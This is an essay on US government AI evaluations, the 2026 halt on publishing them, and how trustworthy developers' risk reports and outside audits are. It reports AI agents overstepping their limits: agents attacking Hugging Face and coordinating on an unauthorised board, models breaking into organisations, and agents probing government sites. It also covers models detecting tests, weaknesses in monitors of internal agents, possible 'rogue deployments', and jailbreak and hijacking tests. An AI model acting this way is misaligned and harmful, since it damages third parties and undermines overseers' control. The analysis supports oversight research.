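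The eight-month gap is an average over five subjects, and the method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability in all of them. A different set of tests would produce a different gap. Although the institute chose the tests, it still published a result in DeepSeek's favor. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. A few months earlier, the institute had listed cost among DeepSeek's shortcomings.

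### Why the institute chose Chinese models

The simplest explanation is that the institute needed no agreement to test the open-weight DeepSeek and Moonshot models, and did not risk losing future tests if its results embarrassed the two companies.

However, the institute could have tested several American models without permission too. OpenAI's gpt-oss is open-weight, and the institute ran it for both of the 2025 reports but did not publish a separate report on it. Any customer could buy access to GPT-5 and Opus 4. A lack of permission therefore can't explain why there is no known stand-alone report from the institute on any American model, open or closed, after the o1 report of December 2024.

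The agreements also did not stop the institute from publishing some results that depended on a developer's help. CAISI's July 2026 report on GLM-5.2 included scores on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software: 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI had tested all three with their system-level filters disabled, and Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Either the agreements allowed CAISI to publish such scores or the companies consented.

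These scores showed American models ahead, which suited everyone on the American side. The 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had included a finding unwelcome to Anthropic, that users could routinely get around the model's safeguards. The later comparisons included no similarly unwelcome scores for American models.

The institute's instructions explain the pattern better. According to NIST, President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 directs the institute to research Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. The plan also tells it to assess American systems, but NIST's summary mentions publication only for the Chinese ones. This fits both the absence of a report on gpt-oss and the timing of the first report on a Chinese model, which appeared a few months after the Trump administration renamed and redirected the institute.

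The institute may also have avoided publishing on American models to keep their developers cooperative. OpenAI might resent a critical report on gpt-oss, even though it could not have stopped the test. But the institute also depended on the companies' goodwill in 2024, and it still published its findings on Claude's safeguards. After that, the administration changed, as did the institute's instructions and the terms of at least one company agreement. OpenAI had signed an updated agreement by August 2025, but its terms are not public. The mandate therefore explains the reports on Chinese models well but only partly explains the silence on American ones, since nothing in NIST's account of it forbids publishing on them.

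The institute also had a respectable public reason to start with Chinese models. American developers publish long system cards, but Z.ai had released no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking, agent hijacking or safeguards, so the government report was more useful on these risks than anything the developer had published. Many American companies needed the information. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that businesses across the economy were already using Chinese open-weight models, that much of this use was hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations might miss differences in how the models behave.

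### From the May agreements to the June halt

In spring 2026 the White House began to intervene more directly in the institute. A former Anthropic researcher became its director in April, and within days the White House asked him to resign. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic.

In May the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement also mentioned more than 40 completed evaluations and testing in classified settings. White House officials told the institute to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. As far as is publicly known, taking the page down did not cancel the agreements, but it removed the government's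 own account of them.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. A letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) sets out its main terms. The order told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of advanced models. The same agencies would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director would decide when it was appropriate to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

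The order thus gave security officials much of the work the institute had been doing and let the NSA's director decide who would see the results. It did not name the institute among the agencies leading the new process. The White House published a national-security memo at about the same time, and its section on AI threats did not mention the institute either.

On 9 June the Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told the institute to stop publishing its model assessments while they put the order into effect. The instruction was temporary, at least in form, and the institute kept testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said the entire administration was working closely together and praised Cairncross.

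Some officials were upset with Cairncross because they thought the order had directed a new group to do the institute's existing work. They took the halt as a sign that he and his allies wanted more control over testing. Bureaucratic rivalry and a real concern about security could each explain the halt, and the reporting does not show which mattered more.

As far as anyone has reported, the companies did not ask for the halt. In a policy blueprint published the week before, OpenAI called for the institute to have more resources and responsibilities. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the institute was capable of sophisticated testing, and its representatives lobbied administration officials to preserve the institute's power.

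This support does not show that OpenAI wanted more results published. OpenAI already worked with the institute and knew its staff, while the new order might give release decisions to officials who could consider a model risky and delay it. That alone could be a sensible reason to prefer the institute. Still, the support counts against the explanation that developers were mainly responsible for the lack of published American results, as does the fact that government officials told the institute to stop publishing in June 2026.

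Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 30 June in his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He asked them to let the institute publish its research "to the extent possible". His main examples were the institute's reports on Chinese models. He wrote that they had shown how those models compared with American ones and had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also argued that published findings help outside researchers and companies improve their own tests.

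### The case for secrecy

The security argument was much stronger in June 2026 than in 2024, when the two institutes published their joint reports. The two models covered in those reports could do little that other models couldn't. Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, and testers had begun to run out of tasks it couldn't do.

A government that wants to know how dangerous such a model is has good reason to test it against the systems it must protect, including power grids, banks and military networks. It may want to use unrepaired flaws in those tests. The results would show which systems are weak. Even a score alone could be revealing if readers knew what the test covered, because a foreign government could learn from a high score that a certain kind of attack works.

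The NSA can also compare a model with what it knows about real foreign hackers. That comparison would be far more useful to a president than a score on a set of puzzles, but publishing it would disclose how much the agency knows about the hackers. Several results that look harmless separately can also reveal something important together, and officials can't take a result back after publishing it.

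A public ranking of unreleased American models would also help foreign spies decide which one to steal, a danger Budd acknowledged in the same letter where he asked for publication to resume. And companies may be more willing to hand over an unfiltered model if they know the results will stay classified. A pause while officials decide what is safe to publish is therefore defensible.

But these arguments for withholding information are strong for tests on real government systems and for unrepaired flaws, and weak for results on open-weight models, which foreign governments can download and test themselves. They are also fairly weak for summary scores on public benchmarks. The UK institute published such scores for Mythos Preview in April, and the US institute published its own score for the same model after the halt, so someone in the administration presumably considered that safe.

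Security concerns also don't easily justify permanently ending civilian reports. The order concerned hacking, while the institute also tests models on biology, chemistry and safeguards. The NSA could also run its classified tests while the institute published separate unclassified ones. Budd suggested roughly this when he asked the administration to let the two work together.

### Two reports after the halt

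CAISI still published some findings after the instruction. In July, it reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

Z.ai had ranked the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding. The institute agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench test.

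GLM-5.2's security findings were more favourable than DeepSeek's. The institute tried 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, chose the best one for each situation, and never hijacked the model. When the institute used software to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but none of ten tasks that asked for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose.

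On 23 July CAISI published again, jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI. They had tested the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had come out a week before. The model reached step 17 on average in "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The best American models did so in 20 on average. The testers could run only a few evaluations because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

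Moonshot planned to release the model's files by 27 July, so the institutes published four days before then. A quick report was useful because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. The timing is also weak evidence against the access explanation, since the institutes apparently did not need downloadable files to publish results on a Chinese model.

It is unclear why these two reports were allowed. Officials may never have meant the halt to cover Chinese models, or they may have made an exception after complaints such as Budd's. The GLM-5.2 report appeared soon after his letter, but the timing alone does not show that he changed anyone's mind. Like the earlier reports, these two focused on Chinese models and included American models for comparison.

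### The unpublished testing framework

The executive order required new rules for testing, and for a while it seemed the public would see them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the Financial Times reported at the start of July that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic way to approve models and might publish it within days. The newspaper also expected the US institute and the NSA to play a crucial part in setting and monitoring the standards. By then the government had restricted or delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

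In August, the White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had not released the document by 10 September, CBS News reported.

Some parts of such a framework may need to stay secret. A developer that knew the exact threshold for a covered model could try to stay just below it, and a description of the classified tests might help an adversary. But an adversary would probably gain little from learning which agency runs a test, how long it may take, or whether a company can challenge the result. Unless these rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies alike.

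The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information, citing a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. Cairncross, who heads that office, was among the officials who had told the institute to stop publishing.

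The June instruction was about results, and the dispute is about the rules. With both withheld, the public can't see how a model did or what the government expected of it. Developers may describe their government tests in system cards, which can make up for some of the missing results, but a company can't explain for the government how officials judge its competitors.

### Leadership, money and the White House

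On 8 November, PBS News published an Associated Press investigation into the institute (*AP sources*, 2026). It reported that the director appointed after the previous one left abruptly in April had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was acting as director alongside his main job, and other staff had left.

Two former government officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money.

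Both could happen. The more immediate problem for public evidence is that an informal reporting line leaves no record of who decided what. If the institute publishes a mild report on an American model, readers will not be able to tell whether its testers found little or an official removed the worst findings. Formal independence would not guarantee publication, but it would make it easier for the institute's staff to insist on it.

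The institute's small budget is a less convincing explanation for its silence. If the Associated Press and Transformer both used a US budget of $10 million a year, the Associated Press's comparison implies a British budget of about $80 million, and Transformer's implies a little under $60 million. They may have used different budget years, exchange rates or definitions of what counts as the institute's spending.

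On either estimate, the American institute had far less money for long reports, which may help explain why it published only three on Chinese models before the halt. But it had enough to complete more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and it included American models in every report it published. A short post with those scores would have cost little, and a lack of money doesn't explain an instruction to stop.

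In August, members of Congress began asking why the institute had stopped making its reports public, and in November the Associated Press said the institute had stopped publishing its research. Both were slightly too broad, given the two July reports, but they are accurate about stand-alone reports on American models, and apparently about all new model reports after July. The institutes' 12 August update to their Kimi K3 assessment was not a new evaluation.

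The institute's website showed little sign that publishing would resume. On 24 November, its home page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, listed the GLM-5.2 report under news and updates but not the later Kimi K3 assessment. The page is therefore not a complete record, and a report could have appeared elsewhere. It also linked to a research post on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, which the institute could write without assessing a new model.

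The renamed institute is still responsible for leading unclassified evaluations of American and foreign systems. Its stated duties also include making voluntary agreements with developers, working with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, and helping with industry standards. None of these duties requires it to publish its findings.

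## How far developers' own reports can be believed

By the end of 2026, government testers had published little on recent American models except about hacking, so outsiders had to rely on developers' own reports for most other risks. A developer has an obvious incentive to report favorably on its own model, but it also knows the model better than anyone else. The best guide to which of these matters more is the set of cases in which someone else could check the developer's claims.

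### What the developer decides

A developer chooses which tests appear in its report, and that choice can affect how capable a model looks. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind American models on its developer's benchmarks and eight months behind on the US institute's, though all the scores may have been accurate.

The developer also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using better instructions and tools, more attempts and more computing time to draw out everything a model can do. A half-hearted test produces a low score, which makes the model look safer when the task is a dangerous one. The UK institute once raised a leading model's hacking score by nearly ten percentage points just by improving the software around it.

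Outsiders can't easily tell how hard the developer tried. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading. Asking was sensible, but METR's conclusion still depended partly on OpenAI's word.

Test results also depend on whether the safeguards were on, because a model may refuse a task it can do. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies must test models both before and after adding safeguards.

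The developer then compares its results with a threshold that it sets itself and can change. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each level, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept the promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy contained ability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed "warning sign" tests, which were still missing.

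A company may have good reasons to revise a policy it wrote before it knew much about the problem. But Anthropic's main version history did not explicitly mention that the company had dropped this promise. Readers had to find the change in a marked-up PDF linked from the same page.

Vague thresholds are common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

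These standards are harsh for a young field. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 54%. The grades apply to the policies, not the system cards, but they matter for system cards because many of them conclude that a model falls below the company's threshold. If the threshold is vague, almost no test result could prove that conclusion wrong.

Finally, developers choose what their reports say and when to publish them. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people started using the model, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reported the UK institute's findings but left out the unfavourable comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

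### What developers know and have admitted

The best argument for trusting developers is that they can examine far more evidence than outside evaluators can. They can test a model for months while training it, study how their own staff use it and read its internal records. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the tighter limits on outside evaluators can make their tests less rigorous. If an independent evaluator finds no problems in three days, that may be weaker evidence of safety than a company finding none in three months.

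Developers have also published findings that made them look bad. Anthropic reported in its Sonnet 4.5 card that the model could often tell when it was being tested, which undermined the company's own results. Its Risk Reports, the second of which was published on 14 August 2026, run to nearly 200 pages and assess the danger from all of the company's models together, including those it uses only internally.

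Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is, the discovery made Anthropic revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk for a past period.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports. He said Anthropic had revealed alarming things it did not have to, and he thought slightly better of the company for it. He added a condition, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

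That condition is hard to check, and a made-up example shows how much depends on it. Suppose one new model in five has a serious flaw that its developer knows about. The developer publishes such a flaw with probability *d* and never invents one. If the card for a new model mentions no serious flaw, the chance that there is one anyway is

0.2(1 − *d*) / (0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8)

If *d* is 0.9, that chance is about 2%, so a clean card is very reassuring. The chance rises to 11% if *d* is 0.5 and about 17% if *d* is 0.2, at which point a clean card should barely change a reader's prior estimate.

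Anthropic's admissions prove that *d* is above zero for Anthropic. Estimating its value would also require a count of the flaws the company found and kept to itself, and only someone with access to its private records could count those. The admissions do show that Anthropic's staff can get approval to publish some bad news, which a company with a shorter or vaguer report has not shown.

### Studies that graded the reporting

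An outsider who could repeat a developer's test wouldn't need to trust the developer much. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,843 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, to see whether each was published with a few basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt and how much randomness was allowed in the answers.

At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of the settings and the developers had supplied none.

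The study also found that 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party. When several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Two honest testers using different settings can get different results, so those disagreements do not show that developers inflate their scores. Most of the data comes from ordinary benchmarks, and developers may document tests of dangerous abilities better or worse than these. The researchers also relied largely on automated collection, which could miss a setting that a company had described elsewhere. The study is good evidence that readers can seldom repeat a test from what the developer publishes, but much weaker evidence about how often the developer's score is wrong.

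*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared their sections on dangerous chemistry and biology abilities with a reporting standard called STREAM, and found that each report contained useful details that the other two lacked. Three reports are too few to show much about the industry as a whole. But if one company can safely publish a detail about its biology tests, its competitors need a specific reason for leaving the same detail out.

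### Whether the evidence supported the conclusions

A developer can describe every test properly and still draw the wrong conclusion from the results. METR has checked for this several times by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports with access to nonpublic material.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This criticism of the argument does not mean the risk was high. Anthropic changed the report, and METR reviewed the new version in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which noted that the argument relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, that Anthropic had only summarised for the public.

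METR could better test Anthropic's claim in the August report, because this time it could compare the claim with the company's own data. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but did not believe AI had yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then spent 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying internal data and interviewing staff.

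METR published its findings on 5 November. Scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. It had read both the public and a private version of the August report, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

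The two numbers measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what the same staff could do without AI, while METR compared the growth in test scores with earlier growth, so Anthropic's statement could have been true at the time. METR also warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and its own researchers disagreed on some points. But METR had seen the private evidence and judged that the public report understated the acceleration. This is the clearest known case of an outsider with deep access finding a developer's risk report too reassuring.

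Anthropic's policy is voluntary, so what the company does depends on its own judgment of whether it has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had probably already reached the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

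### Whether companies respond to outside findings

Outside testing could make up for weak self-reporting if companies acted on what evaluators found and told the public. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler looked for evidence that companies do this. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 findings about frontier models.

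They then kept only the findings that were bad news, concerned a model or developer that a reader could identify, and described something that might be a credible danger under the developers' own published policies. That left 211, of which 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

They found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). A response counted only if the company publicly described a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and said the finding prompted it. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some documented way, and only one led to binding action.

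The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, because a company that fixes a flaw quietly or without crediting the evaluator counts as having given no response. Companies do sometimes fix flaws quietly. OpenAI, for example, repaired the two flaws that the US institute found in ChatGPT agent before telling the public about them. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The researchers could not measure the share fixed privately, and they limited their conclusion to what the public record shows.

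The sample may also make companies look less responsive than they are, because it includes only published findings. Evaluators who work closely with a company, as the UK institute did on OpenAI's biological safeguards, often report weaknesses privately, and companies probably fix those weaknesses fastest.

Even so, the study shows a problem with using system cards as evidence. When an outside report describes a dangerous weakness in a model, readers usually can't find out from the developer whether the weakness is still there.

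The study's first listed author, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote a proposal for evaluators inside companies, the paper by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues on outside access, and *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some of the same people therefore produced both the evidence that outside testing works badly and the plans for improving it. This is a reason to read the study's definitions carefully, but anyone can repeat its counts.

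### How quickly bad news about incidents came out

Outsiders can rarely find out when a company first saw a worrying test result. Incidents are easier to date because they leave traces outside the company and sometimes have victims. Several incidents in 2026 therefore give a rough idea of how long bad news takes to reach the public.

Hugging Face announced the July attack by OpenAI's agents three days after it ended. OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible four days after that announcement, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) describes three break-ins by Anthropic's models during badly configured tests that went back to April. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the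 summer, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

The table adds Anthropic's classifier gap, and for comparison the incident in the UK institute's own tests.

| Incident in 2026 | When the responsible organisation knew | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
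| Claude models broke into three organisations, from April | some time between April and 30 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents probed US government sites, summer | by 25 September | by 25 September | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's classifiers had a gap for eleven months | by 14 August | 14 August | Anthropic |
| Models attacked outside targets during a UK test | 28 July | 4 August | UK institute |

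The public heard about the Hugging Face attack before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were behind it, so the initial delay in disclosing their role shows a failure of monitoring rather than concealment. OpenAI published its detailed report on 26 August, 37 days after the discovery, and METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research published a separate report the same day.

Anthropic's disclosure of its three break-ins is harder to interpret. If the company knew about the first break-in in April, it waited at least three months to tell the public. If it found all three in July while searching old records, it may have disclosed them within days. The classifier gap raises a similar doubt, although Anthropic says most of that delay came from failing to notice the problem.

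These cases weaken the argument that developers deserve trust because they have the best access. OpenAI had its own agents' records and Anthropic had its own classifiers' records, but for a time neither noticed what had gone wrong. An honest report can still leave out a serious problem that the company hasn't found.

The delays are much weaker evidence of how developers handle test results. A test result has no victim who might go public first, as Hugging Face did, so a company has less reason to hurry. But an incident may take weeks to investigate, and a company may wait until a victim has repaired its systems, whereas a test score is ready when the test ends. The table also includes only incidents that became public, so it leaves out the delay for any that a company is still keeping secret.

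### Graded audits

OpenAI agrees that outside evaluations can add to its own evidence, and called them critical to safety in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). The harder problem is telling readers how much an outside evaluator checked, because a system card's mention of an external test could refer to six weeks of work with full access or to two days with a chat window.

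In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show that difference. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At each higher level, they rely less on the company and examine more of the organisation, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. At the highest level, they could rule out deception by the company about anything important.

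The paper recommends the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth are not yet technically possible. For some time, then, even a well-audited company could in principle deceive its auditors, and the level stated on the audit would make that limitation clear.

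Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusions lapse when a change to the model or its safeguards undermines the auditor's assumptions. Under this rule, somebody would have had to check that earlier outside assessments of Opus 4 still applied before Anthropic referred readers of its Opus 4.1 card to them.

The main objection to private auditing is that auditors who depend on the company have a reason to be lenient. The paper recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between a company and its auditor, and a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It also calls for work on ways to pay auditors without relying on the company they audit.

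Removing payment solves only part of the problem. METR accepts no compensation from AI companies for its evaluations, and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments. But it still needs the companies' permission to see unreleased models, and they give it free use of their models for its research. METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023. The companies took part in 12 of them, and the other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. The US institute is funded very differently, but its reports followed a similar pattern. Both have published without a developer's involvement mainly on models that anyone can download.

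### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the only practical way to check some risks, such as the risk that a company wouldn't notice if its agents misbehaved. Those risks depend on live systems that a company can't safely send to an outsider. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

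Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators stay permanently and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could cut only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep control of the text, so the developer could not remove a finding because it was embarrassing. The evaluator would also tell readers whether the cuts affected the report's conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, serious concerns would go to the board, and the developer would publish its plan for dealing with them. If that failed, the evaluator could take the worst cases to a government body.

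*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a third design, in which the company and a separate oversight body would both receive the full findings. Every evaluation would also require a public statement of its scope, result and limitations.

The table compares what a developer could keep from the public under each arrangement, with METR's actual terms at Anthropic in November 2026 as a reference point.

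| Arrangement | Who sees the full findings | What the developer can keep from the public |
|---|---|---|
| System card | the developer | anything the law does not require it to publish |
| METR at Anthropic, November 2026 | METR and Anthropic | any non-public evidence, but not METR's overall conclusions |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | executives, the board and sometimes regulators | sensitive details, through a redacted or summarised version |
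| Verification organisations | the company and an oversight body | confidential information, but not the overall result or its limitations |
| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | the evaluator and the developer, with serious concerns going to the board | narrowly defined sensitive information, with a notice if the cuts matter |

None of these arrangements gives the public all the evidence, and none should, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. But the system card is the only one where nobody outside the company knows what is missing.

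### What METR was able to publish

In the first embedded assessment, at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems that monitor the company's internal agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with Redwood Research, which also found new weaknesses. Both companies let METR say publicly that their monitoring had weaknesses.

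METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was more limited. The evaluators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Because there was so much material, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They still produced details that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, with about 700 joining the attack.

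In the widest exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's posts, as copied in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which of their private evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control.

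METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This conclusion was uncomfortable for all four companies. METR added that they had not cut anything important to its conclusions, except where the report said otherwise.

Under the terms of METR's assessment for its November report on Anthropic, the company could redact any non-public information, but METR could freely publish its general conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. According to METR's statement on the redactions, Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that the public would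 have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

McCandlish defended the cuts in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was warning about.

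This argument is reasonable and fits what the companies allowed METR to publish. They let METR describe gaps in their monitoring, which hurt their reputations, while Anthropic kept secret the methods that sped up its research, which a competitor could copy. Anthropic also let METR publish its judgement that the August report had understated the acceleration.

However, the company that benefited from the secrecy also decided how much to keep secret, in the same month that it planned to sell shares to the public for the first time. The actual terms let it cut any information that was not already public, whereas the rules that Charnock and colleagues propose would have required each cut to fit a narrow definition of sensitive information agreed in advance.

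## What the source of the evidence did to its weight in policy

METR's evaluators could read the evidence that Anthropic cut from their report, but most politicians had only what the companies chose to publish. People who follow AI policy disagree about how much that mattered. Some think officials discounted the companies' warnings as self-serving. Others think the warnings carried extra weight, because a company that calls its own product dangerous seems to be arguing against its interests. A third group thinks the source made little difference, because governments lacked the legal power to act on evidence from anyone.

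### Self-interest, costly warnings and missing powers

The best-known critic of the companies' warnings is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means getting rules that suit a large company and burden its smaller rivals. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

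Sacks called job losses and loss of human control legitimate worries in a May 2025 podcast, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026), an article that strongly favours him. But he complained that Anthropic publicised the most sensational version of each worry without the evidence to support it. By August 2026 he was also attacking plans for pre-release testing as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. That objection does not depend on who supplies the evidence, and would apply equally to a government test that held up a release.

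Others suspected a financial motive. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook. He thought the warnings helped the biggest companies look like safe investments before their share sales and kept smaller competitors out. Trump went further and called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax" designed to help China.

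*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) argues that these stories are clearly false. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. It also notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, years before he had a company to promote. His early concern is good evidence that he means what he says. But both points are much weaker evidence that a particular test result is accurate, because sincere people can exaggerate and the survey was about AI in general.

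Suspicion can weaken even a true warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing laboratories that each have private evidence about a danger and must decide whether to share it. If one laboratory suspects the other of exaggerating the risk to slow its rival down, even compelling evidence may not get them to act together. The model is about companies, but Trump applied the same suspicion to countries in his remark about China.

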